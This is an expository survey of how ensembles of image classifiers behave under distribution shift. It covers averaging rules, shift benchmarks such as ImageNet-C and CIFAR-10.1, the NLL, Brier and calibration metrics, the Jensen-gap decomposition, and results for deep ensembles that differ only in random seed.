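# What ensemble members should differ in under distribution shift: random seeds, hyperparameters, architectures or pretrained backbones

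## Ensembles, distribution shift and the ways members can differ

An ensemble is a group of separately trained machine-learning models whose predictions a fixed rule combines into one. For neural networks that classify images, the rule is usually a plain average. Each network in the group (a member) assigns a probability to each possible class, and the ensemble's prediction is the mean of those probabilities. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, summarise a long literature by saying that ensembles outperform their members so long as the members make different errors. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, and five is the common size according to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods for judging how far to trust a network's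 output. With so few members, it matters a good deal what they differ in.

### Averaging probabilities

Write $f_m(x)$ for the list of class probabilities that member $m$ assigns to an image $x$. The prediction of an ensemble of $M$ members is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x).$$

Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a dog, and the only possible classes are cat, dog and deer.

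| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Member 1 alone would have chosen cat. The ensemble chooses dog, with a probability of 0.50.

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Some researchers average the logits and apply the softmax afterwards, which gives dog 0.55 instead of 0.50 for the same three members. Abe and colleagues average probabilities and note that this is far more common, whereas Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, describe averaging logits. The choice changes the ensemble's confidence and therefore its calibration, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, so figures from papers that average differently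 are not strictly comparable.

### Distribution shift and its test sets

A classifier learns from examples drawn from a distribution, which one can think of as the process that produced them, including which photographs people took, where they uploaded them, and who picked and labelled them. In-distribution data are new examples from the same process. Shifted data come from a different process with the same set of classes, and this change is called distribution shift. In most of the experiments, researchers train on one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and then test on a set that differs from it in a known way. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

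Synthetic corruption is the most controlled form of distribution shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10. The labels don't change, so any fall in accuracy is due to the corruption. The severity levels also let an experimenter measure how a method degrades as the corruption gets worse.

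The benchmark measures average performance over corruptions that don't depend on the network being tested. This is much easier than resisting adversarial examples, which are small distortions that an attacker computes to fool one particular network. Researchers are asked not to train on the benchmark's corruptions. Because some corruptions are harder than others (fog is harder than a change of brightness), Hendrycks and Dietterich also offer a standardised score, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They then average the 15 ratios.

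Re-collected test sets contain new images that have not been deliberately damaged. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the original recipes as closely as possible. Their CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the original labellers. Their ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals and checked by crowd workers.

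ImageNetV2 has three versions, and a network's accuracy depends on which one is used. Crowd workers saw grids of candidate photographs and ticked those that showed a given class, and the share of workers who ticked an image is its selection frequency. The first version matches the distribution of selection frequencies in the original validation set, the second includes only images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third takes the ten most frequently ticked images of each class. Compared with the original set, the average accuracy of the networks tested was about 12 percentage points lower on the first version, 3 points lower on the second and 2 points higher on the third. All three contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs. Recht and colleagues use the first, which is the closest match to the original, as their main test set.

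Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on a faithful copy of the test set mainly to a shift in distribution, that is, to slightly harder images. The loss on the old test set minus the loss on the new one splits into three parts: the effect of years of tuning on the old test images, the effect of a change in the underlying distribution, and sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for about one point either way. Tuning should have hurt the newest networks most, since they came after the most rounds of trial on the old images, yet their accuracy dropped the least. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have added the same fixed amount to every network's drop, which their comparison would miss.

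A third type of test set keeps the classes but changes the source of the images. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) introduces CINIC-10, which combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The ImageNet pictures are noisier and less neatly centred, and the classes are looser (the deer class includes some cows and goats). Of the 90,000 images in the test split, 20,000 come from CIFAR-10, and half of those come from its training set. Scoring a network trained on CIFAR-10 on the whole split therefore tests it partly on its own training images, which makes the shift look milder than it is. The filenames record each image's origin, so an experimenter can leave the CIFAR-10 images out.

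Natural shifts arise in ordinary use. A network trained to find tumours in one hospital's tissue slides has to handle different scanners and stains at the next hospital. One trained to identify animals from a set of wildlife cameras has to handle new vegetation and lighting and a different mix of species when rangers install a camera elsewhere. Several things change at once, in proportions that nobody chose, and there is no severity scale. These shifts matter most to users, and corruption benchmarks only roughly approximate them.

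### Accuracy, NLL, Brier score and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the class with the highest predicted probability is the true one. For $n$ images with true classes $y_i$ and predicted classes $\hat y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if it does not. Accuracy ignores how confident the prediction was, and two further scores take that into account. Let $p_i(c)$ be the probability that the network (or the ensemble) gives to class $c$ for image $i$. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is

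$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i),$$

and the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}\big(p_i(c)-\mathbf 1[c=y_i]\big)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. In the dog example the ensemble's NLL is $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$, and its Brier score is $0.30^2 + (0.50-1)^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.38$. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.01, its NLL on that image is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate the NLL of a whole test set, which matters on shifted data. Both scores can be computed for a single member or for an ensemble. One measure of the members' diversity is the Jensen gap, which is their average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction.

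Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class, and a network is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, exactly 80% are correct. To estimate how far a real network falls short, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights according to how many predictions each bin holds:

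$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The lower bin, for confidence up to 0.5, holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.45. Of these, 20 are right, so accuracy is 0.50 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The upper bin holds the other 60, with an average confidence of 0.90. Of these, 45 are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.11$.

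That figure depends on the bins. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, average confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.65, so the ECE drops to 0.07 because the lower group's underconfidence offsets some of the upper group's overconfidence. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image has 10% accuracy and 10% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Its NLL of 2.3 shows the problem. NLL and Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, so ECE is best read alongside one of them.

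Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a single positive number, the temperature, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

Scaling an ensemble's members before averaging them can change the ensemble's answer. If Member 1 in the example had put all its probability on cat, the average would have been 0.43 for cat against 0.40 for dog. An overconfident member has more influence on the mean than its accuracy justifies. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues scale every network before combining them, and the temperatures they fit for their main set of networks run from 0.3 to 1.7, so the raw confidences were on quite different scales. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a related reason for scaling first: differences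 in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration between models. These arguments do not necessarily hold for shifted data, because temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples resemble the test examples. Gillis and Trappenberg credit it with better calibration only in-distribution.

### Five kinds of difference

Two networks can differ because of chance alone or because almost everything about their training was different. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues order these differences from those that produce the most similar pairs to those that produce the least similar. They classify each network by how its training differs from that of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that is the standard baseline on ImageNet.

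1. **Random seed.** The second network is another ResNet-50 with identical settings. The seed fixes the random starting weights, and usually also the order in which the training images arrive.
2. **Hyperparameters.** These are the settings that a researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate. An example is a ResNet-50 trained with a dropout rate of 0.3, which means that training switches off a random 30% of the units in the affected layers at each step.
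3. **Architecture.** The second network has a different design but learns from the same labelled images, for instance a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.
4. **Training objective.** The images stay the same and the task changes. SimCLR first learns to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same photograph, without using labels, a method known as contrastive learning. The labels come in only when the network is fine-tuned afterwards.
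5. **Training data.** The second network learned from another and usually much larger collection. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images from the web paired with their accompanying text, is the best-known case.

An ensemble whose members differ only in the random seed is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. It is homogeneous because its members share one design and training procedure. An ensemble whose members differ in more than the seed is heterogeneous.

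Pairs of models further down the ordering often differ in several factors at once. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that a change of architecture normally comes with retuned hyperparameters, and that a change of objective or data often brings a new architecture too. CLIP differs from the ResNet-50 in both its data and its objective. BiT, pretrained on Google's large labelled collection JFT, keeps the ordinary supervised objective and so comes closer to isolating the effect of the data, though it still differs in other respects. When a pair far down the ordering makes very different errors, it is therefore often hard to tell which change is responsible.

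In practice, the last two kinds of difference, the training objective and the training data, tend to come together in the choice of a backbone. A backbone is a network pretrained on a large dataset that others reuse for their own task, with or without further training. Someone building an ensemble therefore has four choices of what to vary: the seed alone, the hyperparameters, the architecture (which an automated search may pick) or the backbone.

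For a given number of members, it is not obvious which of these choices most improves accuracy and calibration on shifted data, or whether differences that help on in-distribution data still help under shift. The choices also affect how good each member is. Changing only the seed gives a network about as good as the first, but changing the learning rate, architecture or backbone may give a worse one. The added diversity then has to make up for that loss before it improves the ensemble.

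## How disagreement changes the loss, accuracy and calibration of the average

Averaging can make up for weaker members only to the extent that the members disagree. For NLL and the Brier score, one can calculate exactly how far disagreement lowers the ensemble's loss below the mean loss of its members. Disagreement is less closely linked to accuracy, and it can improve or worsen calibration.

### The Jensen gap

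Take one image with true class $y$. Write $\ell(f_m, y)$ for the loss of member $m$ on that image and $\ell(\bar f, y)$ for the loss of the averaged prediction. Then

$$\ell(\bar f, y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ell(f_m, y)}_{\text{average member loss}} - \underbrace{\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ell(f_m, y) - \ell(\bar f, y)\Big]}_{\text{Jensen gap}}.$$

This equation is true by definition, because the average member loss appears twice and cancels. It becomes useful with Jensen's inequality, which states that the value of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl) at the average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points. NLL and the Brier score are both convex in the predicted probabilities, so the gap cannot be negative, and the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members.

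*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) plots each ensemble as a point, with the gap on one axis and the average member NLL on the other. Ensembles with the same loss lie along a diagonal. A change to the members that raises both quantities lowers the ensemble's loss only if the gap grows by more than the average member NLL does.

For NLL, the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss on one image is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the members' true-class probabilities.

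| True-class probabilities | Average member loss | Ensemble loss | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The second pair's gap is twelve times as large as the first's, but its ensemble loss is nearly twice as high. The extra diversity came from making one member worse. Replacing its 0.5 with a 0.1 raised the average member loss by 0.805 and the gap by only 0.468, so the ensemble loss rose by 0.337.

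For the Brier score the gap has a simpler form. Write $\mathbf 1_y$ for the true label as a list of 0s with a single 1, and split each member's error into two parts, $f_m - \mathbf 1_y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - \mathbf 1_y)$. Square this and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations $f_m - \bar f$ add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert f_m - \mathbf 1_y\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - \mathbf 1_y\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert f_m - \bar f\rVert^2.$$

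The left side is the members' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's Brier score. The last term is the gap between them, which is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. In the dog photograph example, the three members have Brier scores of 0.86, 0.14 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.473, and the ensemble scores 0.380. The difference of 0.093 is the sum of the variances for cat (0.047), dog (0.027) and deer (0.020).

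In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues give this result in the main text with the sign reversed, as the ensemble's score minus the average member's score. Since a variance is never negative, that version would make every ensemble worse than its average member, which contradicts the inequality just above it. The derivation in their appendix has the right sign.

Computing the NLL gap requires labels because the gap depends only on the probabilities of the true class. The Brier gap does not depend on the label, so one can measure it on unlabelled images from a new source.

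### How far the ensemble can fall behind its best member

Jensen's inequality limits the ensemble's loss from above. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, add a limit from below. On any image, for NLL,

$$\text{best member's loss} \;\le\; \text{ensemble loss} \;\le\; \text{average member loss}.$$

On any image, the ensemble's loss lies between the loss of its best member and the average loss of its members. The best member is the one that gives the true class the highest probability. The ensemble's averaged probability cannot exceed that value, and the negative logarithm falls as the probability rises, so the ensemble's loss cannot be below the best member's. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble's loss also cannot exceed the members' average loss. For example, if two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and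 0.1, the best member's loss is 0.105, the ensemble's loss is 0.693 and the members' average loss is 1.204.

An average of $M$ probabilities is at least the largest of them divided by $M$, so the ensemble's NLL on an image is at most the best member's NLL plus $\ln M$, which is 1.61 for five members. If one member is confidently right, the ensemble's loss is therefore at most slightly above $\ln M$, even if all the other members are confidently wrong.

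The "best member" here is an oracle, chosen separately for each image using the true label. It is usually a different network from one image to the next, so an ensemble can have a lower loss than each of its members over a whole test set, but never a lower loss than the oracle. An ensemble can also have a higher loss than its strongest member. If one network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every image and another gives it 0.5, the first network alone has a loss of 0.105 and their average has a loss of 0.357.

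The lower limit is specific to NLL. Suppose the true class is dog, and one member splits its probability equally between dog and cat while another splits it equally between dog and deer. Each has a Brier score of 0.50. Their average gives dog 0.50 and cat and deer 0.25 each, for a better Brier score of 0.375. The score improves because the members' errors fall on different wrong classes and partly cancel, whereas NLL ignores how probability is spread over the wrong classes.

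### Ways to measure diversity

Researchers use several other measures besides the Jensen gap, and each of them also responds to something other than disagreement.

| Measure | Calculation | Labels needed | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL gap | Average member NLL minus ensemble NLL | Yes | Confident errors by one member, overall confidence |
| Variance (the Brier gap) | Variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes | No | Overall confidence |
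| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members | No | Overall confidence |
| Normalised disagreement | Share of images on which two members predict different classes, divided by their average error rate | Yes | Very high error rates |
| Error inconsistency | Share of images that exactly one of two members classifies correctly | Yes | A difference in accuracy between the two |
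| Oracle loss | Average over images of the best member's loss | Yes | Better members |

Entropy, in the third row, measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. It is $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

The measures based on probabilities change when the networks become more or less confident, even if no predicted class changes. With two classes, dividing the logits of the 0.9 and 0.1 pair by a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The members still predict opposite classes, but the NLL gap drops from 0.511 to 0.144.

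Raw disagreement is hard to compare between networks of different accuracy, because less accurate networks have more room to disagree. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of images can predict different classes on at most 10% of them, whereas two that are each wrong on 30% can differ on up to 60%. Dividing by the error rate corrects for this, except when the networks are very poor. Two networks that guess at random among ten classes differ on 90% of images and are wrong on 90%, so their normalised disagreement is 1, but combining them gains nothing.

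Error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of two members classifies correctly, is at least as large as the gap between their accuracies. If one network is 80% accurate and another 60%, their error inconsistency is at least 20%, even if the weaker network is never right where the stronger one is wrong. Two members that choose different wrong classes count as consistent, although averaging might still benefit from the difference.

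Zaidi and colleagues treat a lower oracle loss as a sign of greater diversity, all else being equal. The two worked pairs show why this condition matters. Both have an oracle loss of 0.105, because each contains a member that gives the true class a probability of 0.9, yet their ensemble losses are 0.357 and 0.693. In practice, measures of diversity often move together. Abe and colleagues found that the Jensen gap correlated highly with other measures in their 2023 experiments. Where members differ a lot in quality or confidence, as they may in a heterogeneous ensemble, it is safer to report the average member loss alongside any measure of diversity.

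### Why accuracy has no such guarantee

Accuracy jumps when the top class changes, so it isn't convex in the probabilities and Jensen's inequality does not apply to it. In the version of the dog example where an overconfident Member 1 tips the ensemble to cat, Member 1 gives the true class zero probability, so the members' average NLL is infinite, while the ensemble's is 0.92. An ensemble can therefore have better NLL than its members' average on an image but worse accuracy.

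Most of the theory for accuracy concerns the majority vote, in which each member votes for its predicted class. This theory does not directly cover averaged probabilities, because a vote ignores confidence. If three classifiers each misclassify 10% of images in a two-class problem, the accuracy of their majority vote depends on which images each one gets wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Normalised disagreement | Error of the majority vote |
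|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong on the same images | 0 | 10% |
| Every error occurs in exactly two members at once | 1 | 15% |
| No two members are wrong on the same image | 2 | 0% |

The middle row is the worst arrangement because every error falls on an example where a bare majority of the classifiers is wrong. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) gives the general argument that, with an odd number $m$ of voters and an average error rate $p$, the vote's error can be as high as $2mp/(m+1)$, which approaches $2p$ as $m$ grows. The middle row also shows that more disagreement can come with a worse vote, since three identical classifiers would have done better.

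Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, rule out such arrangements with a condition that they call competence. For each image, let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong. The ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and ½,

$$P\big(W \in [t, \tfrac12)\big) \ \ge\ P\big(W \in [\tfrac12, 1-t]\big).$$

The vote's error rate never exceeds the members' average error rate if images that a minority of members get wrong are at least as common as images that a similar-sized minority get right.

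The condition also allows a forecast of how much the vote gains. Theisen and colleagues define the improvement rate as the share of the average error that voting removes, and relate it to the ratio of disagreement to error. This ratio is normalised disagreement, except that they draw the two members independently, so a member can be paired with itself. (For an ensemble of three, that makes their ratio two-thirds of the figures in the table above.) For $K$ classes,

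$$\text{ratio} \ \ge\ \text{improvement rate} \ \ge\ \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{ratio} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

The upper limit holds because a vote can correct a member only on images where that member disagrees with the vote. If the ratio is 0.3, voting removes at most 30% of the errors. The lower limit is weaker. With ten classes it is 1.8 times the ratio minus 2.6, so it guarantees an improvement only when the ratio exceeds 1.44.

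In these experiments the improvement rate rose almost linearly with the ratio. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two. The slope differed between kinds of model trained on the same data, so a ratio measured on one kind does not predict the improvement rate for another.

Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many widths and batch sizes. The ratio fell below 1 only when the networks were large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Large image classifiers often come close to a perfect fit, which leaves limited room for voting to help.

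Competence was satisfied for these CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1 and on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions tested, so the guarantee seems to hold under moderate shift. Competence failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, which the paper suggests may be noise from small test sets.

### Why the average is less confident than its members

The variance that lowers the Brier score also lowers confidence, by the same amount. To see this, measure the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(f) = 1 - \sum_c f(c)^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Abe and colleagues (in the 2022 paper) derive

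$$U(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(f_m) + \text{variance}.$$

In the dog example, the members' average uncertainty is 0.527 and the ensemble's is 0.620, again a difference of 0.093. Likewise, the entropy of the averaged prediction is never below the members' average entropy.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, relate this to calibration. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score equals its average uncertainty $U$. The Brier score minus $U$ is positive for a forecaster that is overconfident on the whole and negative for one that is underconfident on the whole. Averaging lowers the Brier score and raises $U$, each by the variance, so the difference falls by twice the variance. Rahaman and Thiery prove this for two classes, and adding the two identities above proves it for any number.

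Averaging therefore moves predictions towards underconfidence however well or badly calibrated the members are, and moves them further when the members disagree more. This corrects some or all of the overconfidence when the members are overconfident, but it makes the average underconfident when the members are calibrated and their predictions differ.

Averaging calibrated members can produce a miscalibrated ensemble. For example, two networks classify images as cat or dog, the classes are equally common, and each network relies on a different clue that is right 80% of the time. The clues fail independently. Each network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8, so it is perfectly calibrated. The networks agree on 68% of images, and on those the average is still 0.8, although their shared answer is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The average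 is too low when they agree because it ignores the extra evidence from a second independent clue.

Rahaman and Thiery tested this on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained residual networks on all 50,000 training images and averaged their predictions with and without temperature scaling.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
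| Average of those members | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Members, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of unscaled members, then scaled once | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The members as trained were overconfident, and averaging them reduced the ECE. After scaling brought each member close to calibration, averaging raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. The NLL and Brier score of the average were still much better than those of its members, as the decomposition requires. The NLL gap also depended on confidence, and was about 0.39 for the unscaled members and 0.21 for the scaled ones, although scaling changed none of their predicted classes.

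Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction. In all their experiments that temperature was below 1, so it raised the ensemble's confidence. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues scale each member before averaging, which evens out the members' influence on the mean but does not calibrate the result. An ensemble of very different members therefore probably needs a second temperature after the averaging.

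Some training methods make individual networks less confident. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Label smoothing moves a little of the label's probability from the true class to the others. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) tested mixup with three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including deep ensembles of four networks. Accuracy improved and ECE got worse in every case, because the networks trained with mixup were already underconfident and averaging made their predictions more so. Label smoothing had the same effect, most clearly when the smoothing was strong.

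The harm to calibration increases with the number of members. In an experiment by Rahaman and Thiery with strong mixup and only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score kept improving. The effect was small on ImageNet, where Wen and colleagues report that adding mixup to an ensemble whose members share most of their weights raised ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%.

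Their correction applies mixup only to classes on which the network is currently overconfident, and rechecks this on validation data after every training epoch. It cut the ImageNet ensemble's ECE to 1.5%, and on the CIFAR sets it reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with ordinary mixup. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) proposes a different augmentation for each member, mixed with some unaltered images, and reports better accuracy and calibration on both in-distribution and shifted data. Augmentation therefore does not always harm an ensemble's calibration, and its effect depends on how confident it leaves the members.

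Distribution shift usually has the opposite effect, making networks more overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the training set, using SimCLR features, and found that overconfidence grew with distance at every mixup strength. Wen and colleagues also found that networks became overconfident as the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C grew more severe. An ensemble that is slightly underconfident in-distribution can therefore be better calibrated on shifted data than one tuned to be exactly calibrated in-distribution.

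That does not always happen. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with strong mixup and tested them on the Gaussian noise images of CIFAR-10-C. The single networks had an ECE of 6.6% and the ensemble had 15.1%, because the members were so underconfident to begin with that they remained underconfident on the noisy images. Fitting one temperature after averaging reduced the ECE to 1.7%. This result covers one corruption and a very small training set, so it is weak evidence that fitting a temperature after averaging works under shift in general.

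### The same members on a different test set

The loss on a test set is an average over its images, so the decomposition for the whole set is

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(\bar f(x),y)\big] = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\frac1M\sum_m \ell(f_m(x),y)\Big] - \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\text{Jensen gap}(x,y)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the test images come from. The identity holds for every $p$. The size of each term depends on $p$, and all of them can change under shift while the networks stay exactly as they were.

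In an invented example, images are either clear or murky. The two members of Pair A give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on clear images, and 0.9 and 0.1 on murky ones. The members of Pair B are identical and give it 0.75 on clear images and 0.4 on murky ones. Clear images make up 90% of the in-distribution data and 50% of the shifted data.

| | Test data | Average member NLL | Jensen gap | Ensemble NLL |
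|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | In-distribution | 0.480 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| Pair B | In-distribution | 0.351 | 0 | 0.351 |
| Pair A | Shifted | 0.802 | 0.277 | 0.525 |
| Pair B | Shifted | 0.602 | 0 | 0.602 |

Pair B would be chosen on in-distribution data, but Pair A is better on the shifted data. With other numbers, the reversal could go the other way or not happen. Pair A's gap tripled under shift and its loss still rose by a third, so a larger gap on shifted data doesn't mean that the ensemble performs well there. The Brier version of the gap can be computed without labels, and Abe and colleagues usually found it higher on shifted data in their 2022 experiments. Computing the average member loss does require labels, and the gap alone doesn't show how good the ensemble is.

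## Members that differ only in random seed

Networks that differ only in random seed perform about equally well, so the average member loss of a deep ensemble is about the loss of a typical single network. The ensemble therefore improves on a single network by the full Jensen gap. The size of the gap depends on how much the members' predictions differ due to chance alone.

### What the seed changes

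The seed is the number that initializes a training program's random number generator. The program uses the random numbers to set the network's small starting weights and to shuffle the training images before each pass, which determines the images in each batch (the group of perhaps 128 images used to compute one update). It also uses them to choose which units to switch off at each step if the network uses dropout, and how to crop or flip images if training does so at random.

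The random seed affects the trained model because a network with hidden layers has a non-convex loss with many low regions. Training moves the weights a small step downhill after each batch, so the region where it settles depends on the initial weights and the order of the batches. In logistic regression, which has a single layer, the loss is convex, so training approaches the same minimum from any starting point and the seed matters little.

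Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not the function it computes. An ensemble therefore helps only if the low-loss regions its members reach correspond to different functions. The main evidence that they do comes from Fort and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Gillis and Trappenberg. Fort and colleagues compared networks trained from different starting weights with snapshots taken along a single training run and with networks sampled from the region around that run. The snapshots and samples often had quite different weights but made similar predictions, while the networks with different starting weights made different predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the solutions reached from different starts as separate basins with barriers of high loss between them, whereas methods that explore the surroundings of one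 trained network stay in a single basin.

### Deep ensembles from 2016 to 2026

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained every member on the whole training set in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016 preprint, 2017 conference paper). They found that random starting weights and random shuffling of the data were enough for good performance. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested the method under distribution shift, where it outperformed stochastic variational inference, which fits a probability distribution over the weights of one network. Later comparisons commonly used their set-up.

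Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) used a lighter version of that protocol in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and tested them on the ordinary test set and on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the strongest level. Each ensemble had four members. The figures are means over five repetitions.

| | Test data | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
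| Single network | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 0.237 | 3.4% |
| MC dropout | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.1% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.230 | 3.2% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.7% |
| Single network | CIFAR-10-C | 55.8% | 2.545 | 32.3% |
| MC dropout | CIFAR-10-C | 57.8% | 2.054 | 25.1% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10-C | 54.7% | 2.357 | 30.8% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10-C | 57.5% | 1.682 | 20.6% |

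The two other methods are substitutes for a deep ensemble that use less compute. MC dropout trains one network, keeps dropout on at test time and averages the predictions from several passes, here four. BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, which each member rescales with a few learned numbers of its own.

The deep ensemble lowers NLL by about a third on both test sets. It removes about 19% of the single network's errors on CIFAR-10 but only about 4% on the corrupted images. Calibration improves on both, though the ensemble's ECE on the corrupted images is still very poor at 20.6%. If overconfidence accounts for all of the calibration error there, the ensemble was about 78% confident on average while being right 57.5% of the time, and the single network was about 88% confident while being right 55.8% of the time. Ensembling over seeds therefore makes a classifier less overconfident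 under severe shift without making it much more accurate.

Zamyatin and colleagues write that the deep ensemble had the best accuracy on every benchmark, but MC dropout was 0.3 points ahead on the corrupted images, which is within the margin of error. Part of the ensemble's improvement in NLL and ECE may come from its members, which were apparently a little less confident than the single networks even before averaging. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an entropy of 0.136 for the ensemble and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.037, so the members' average entropy must be 0.099. The single networks had an entropy of 0.073, and members that differ only in seed should match them.

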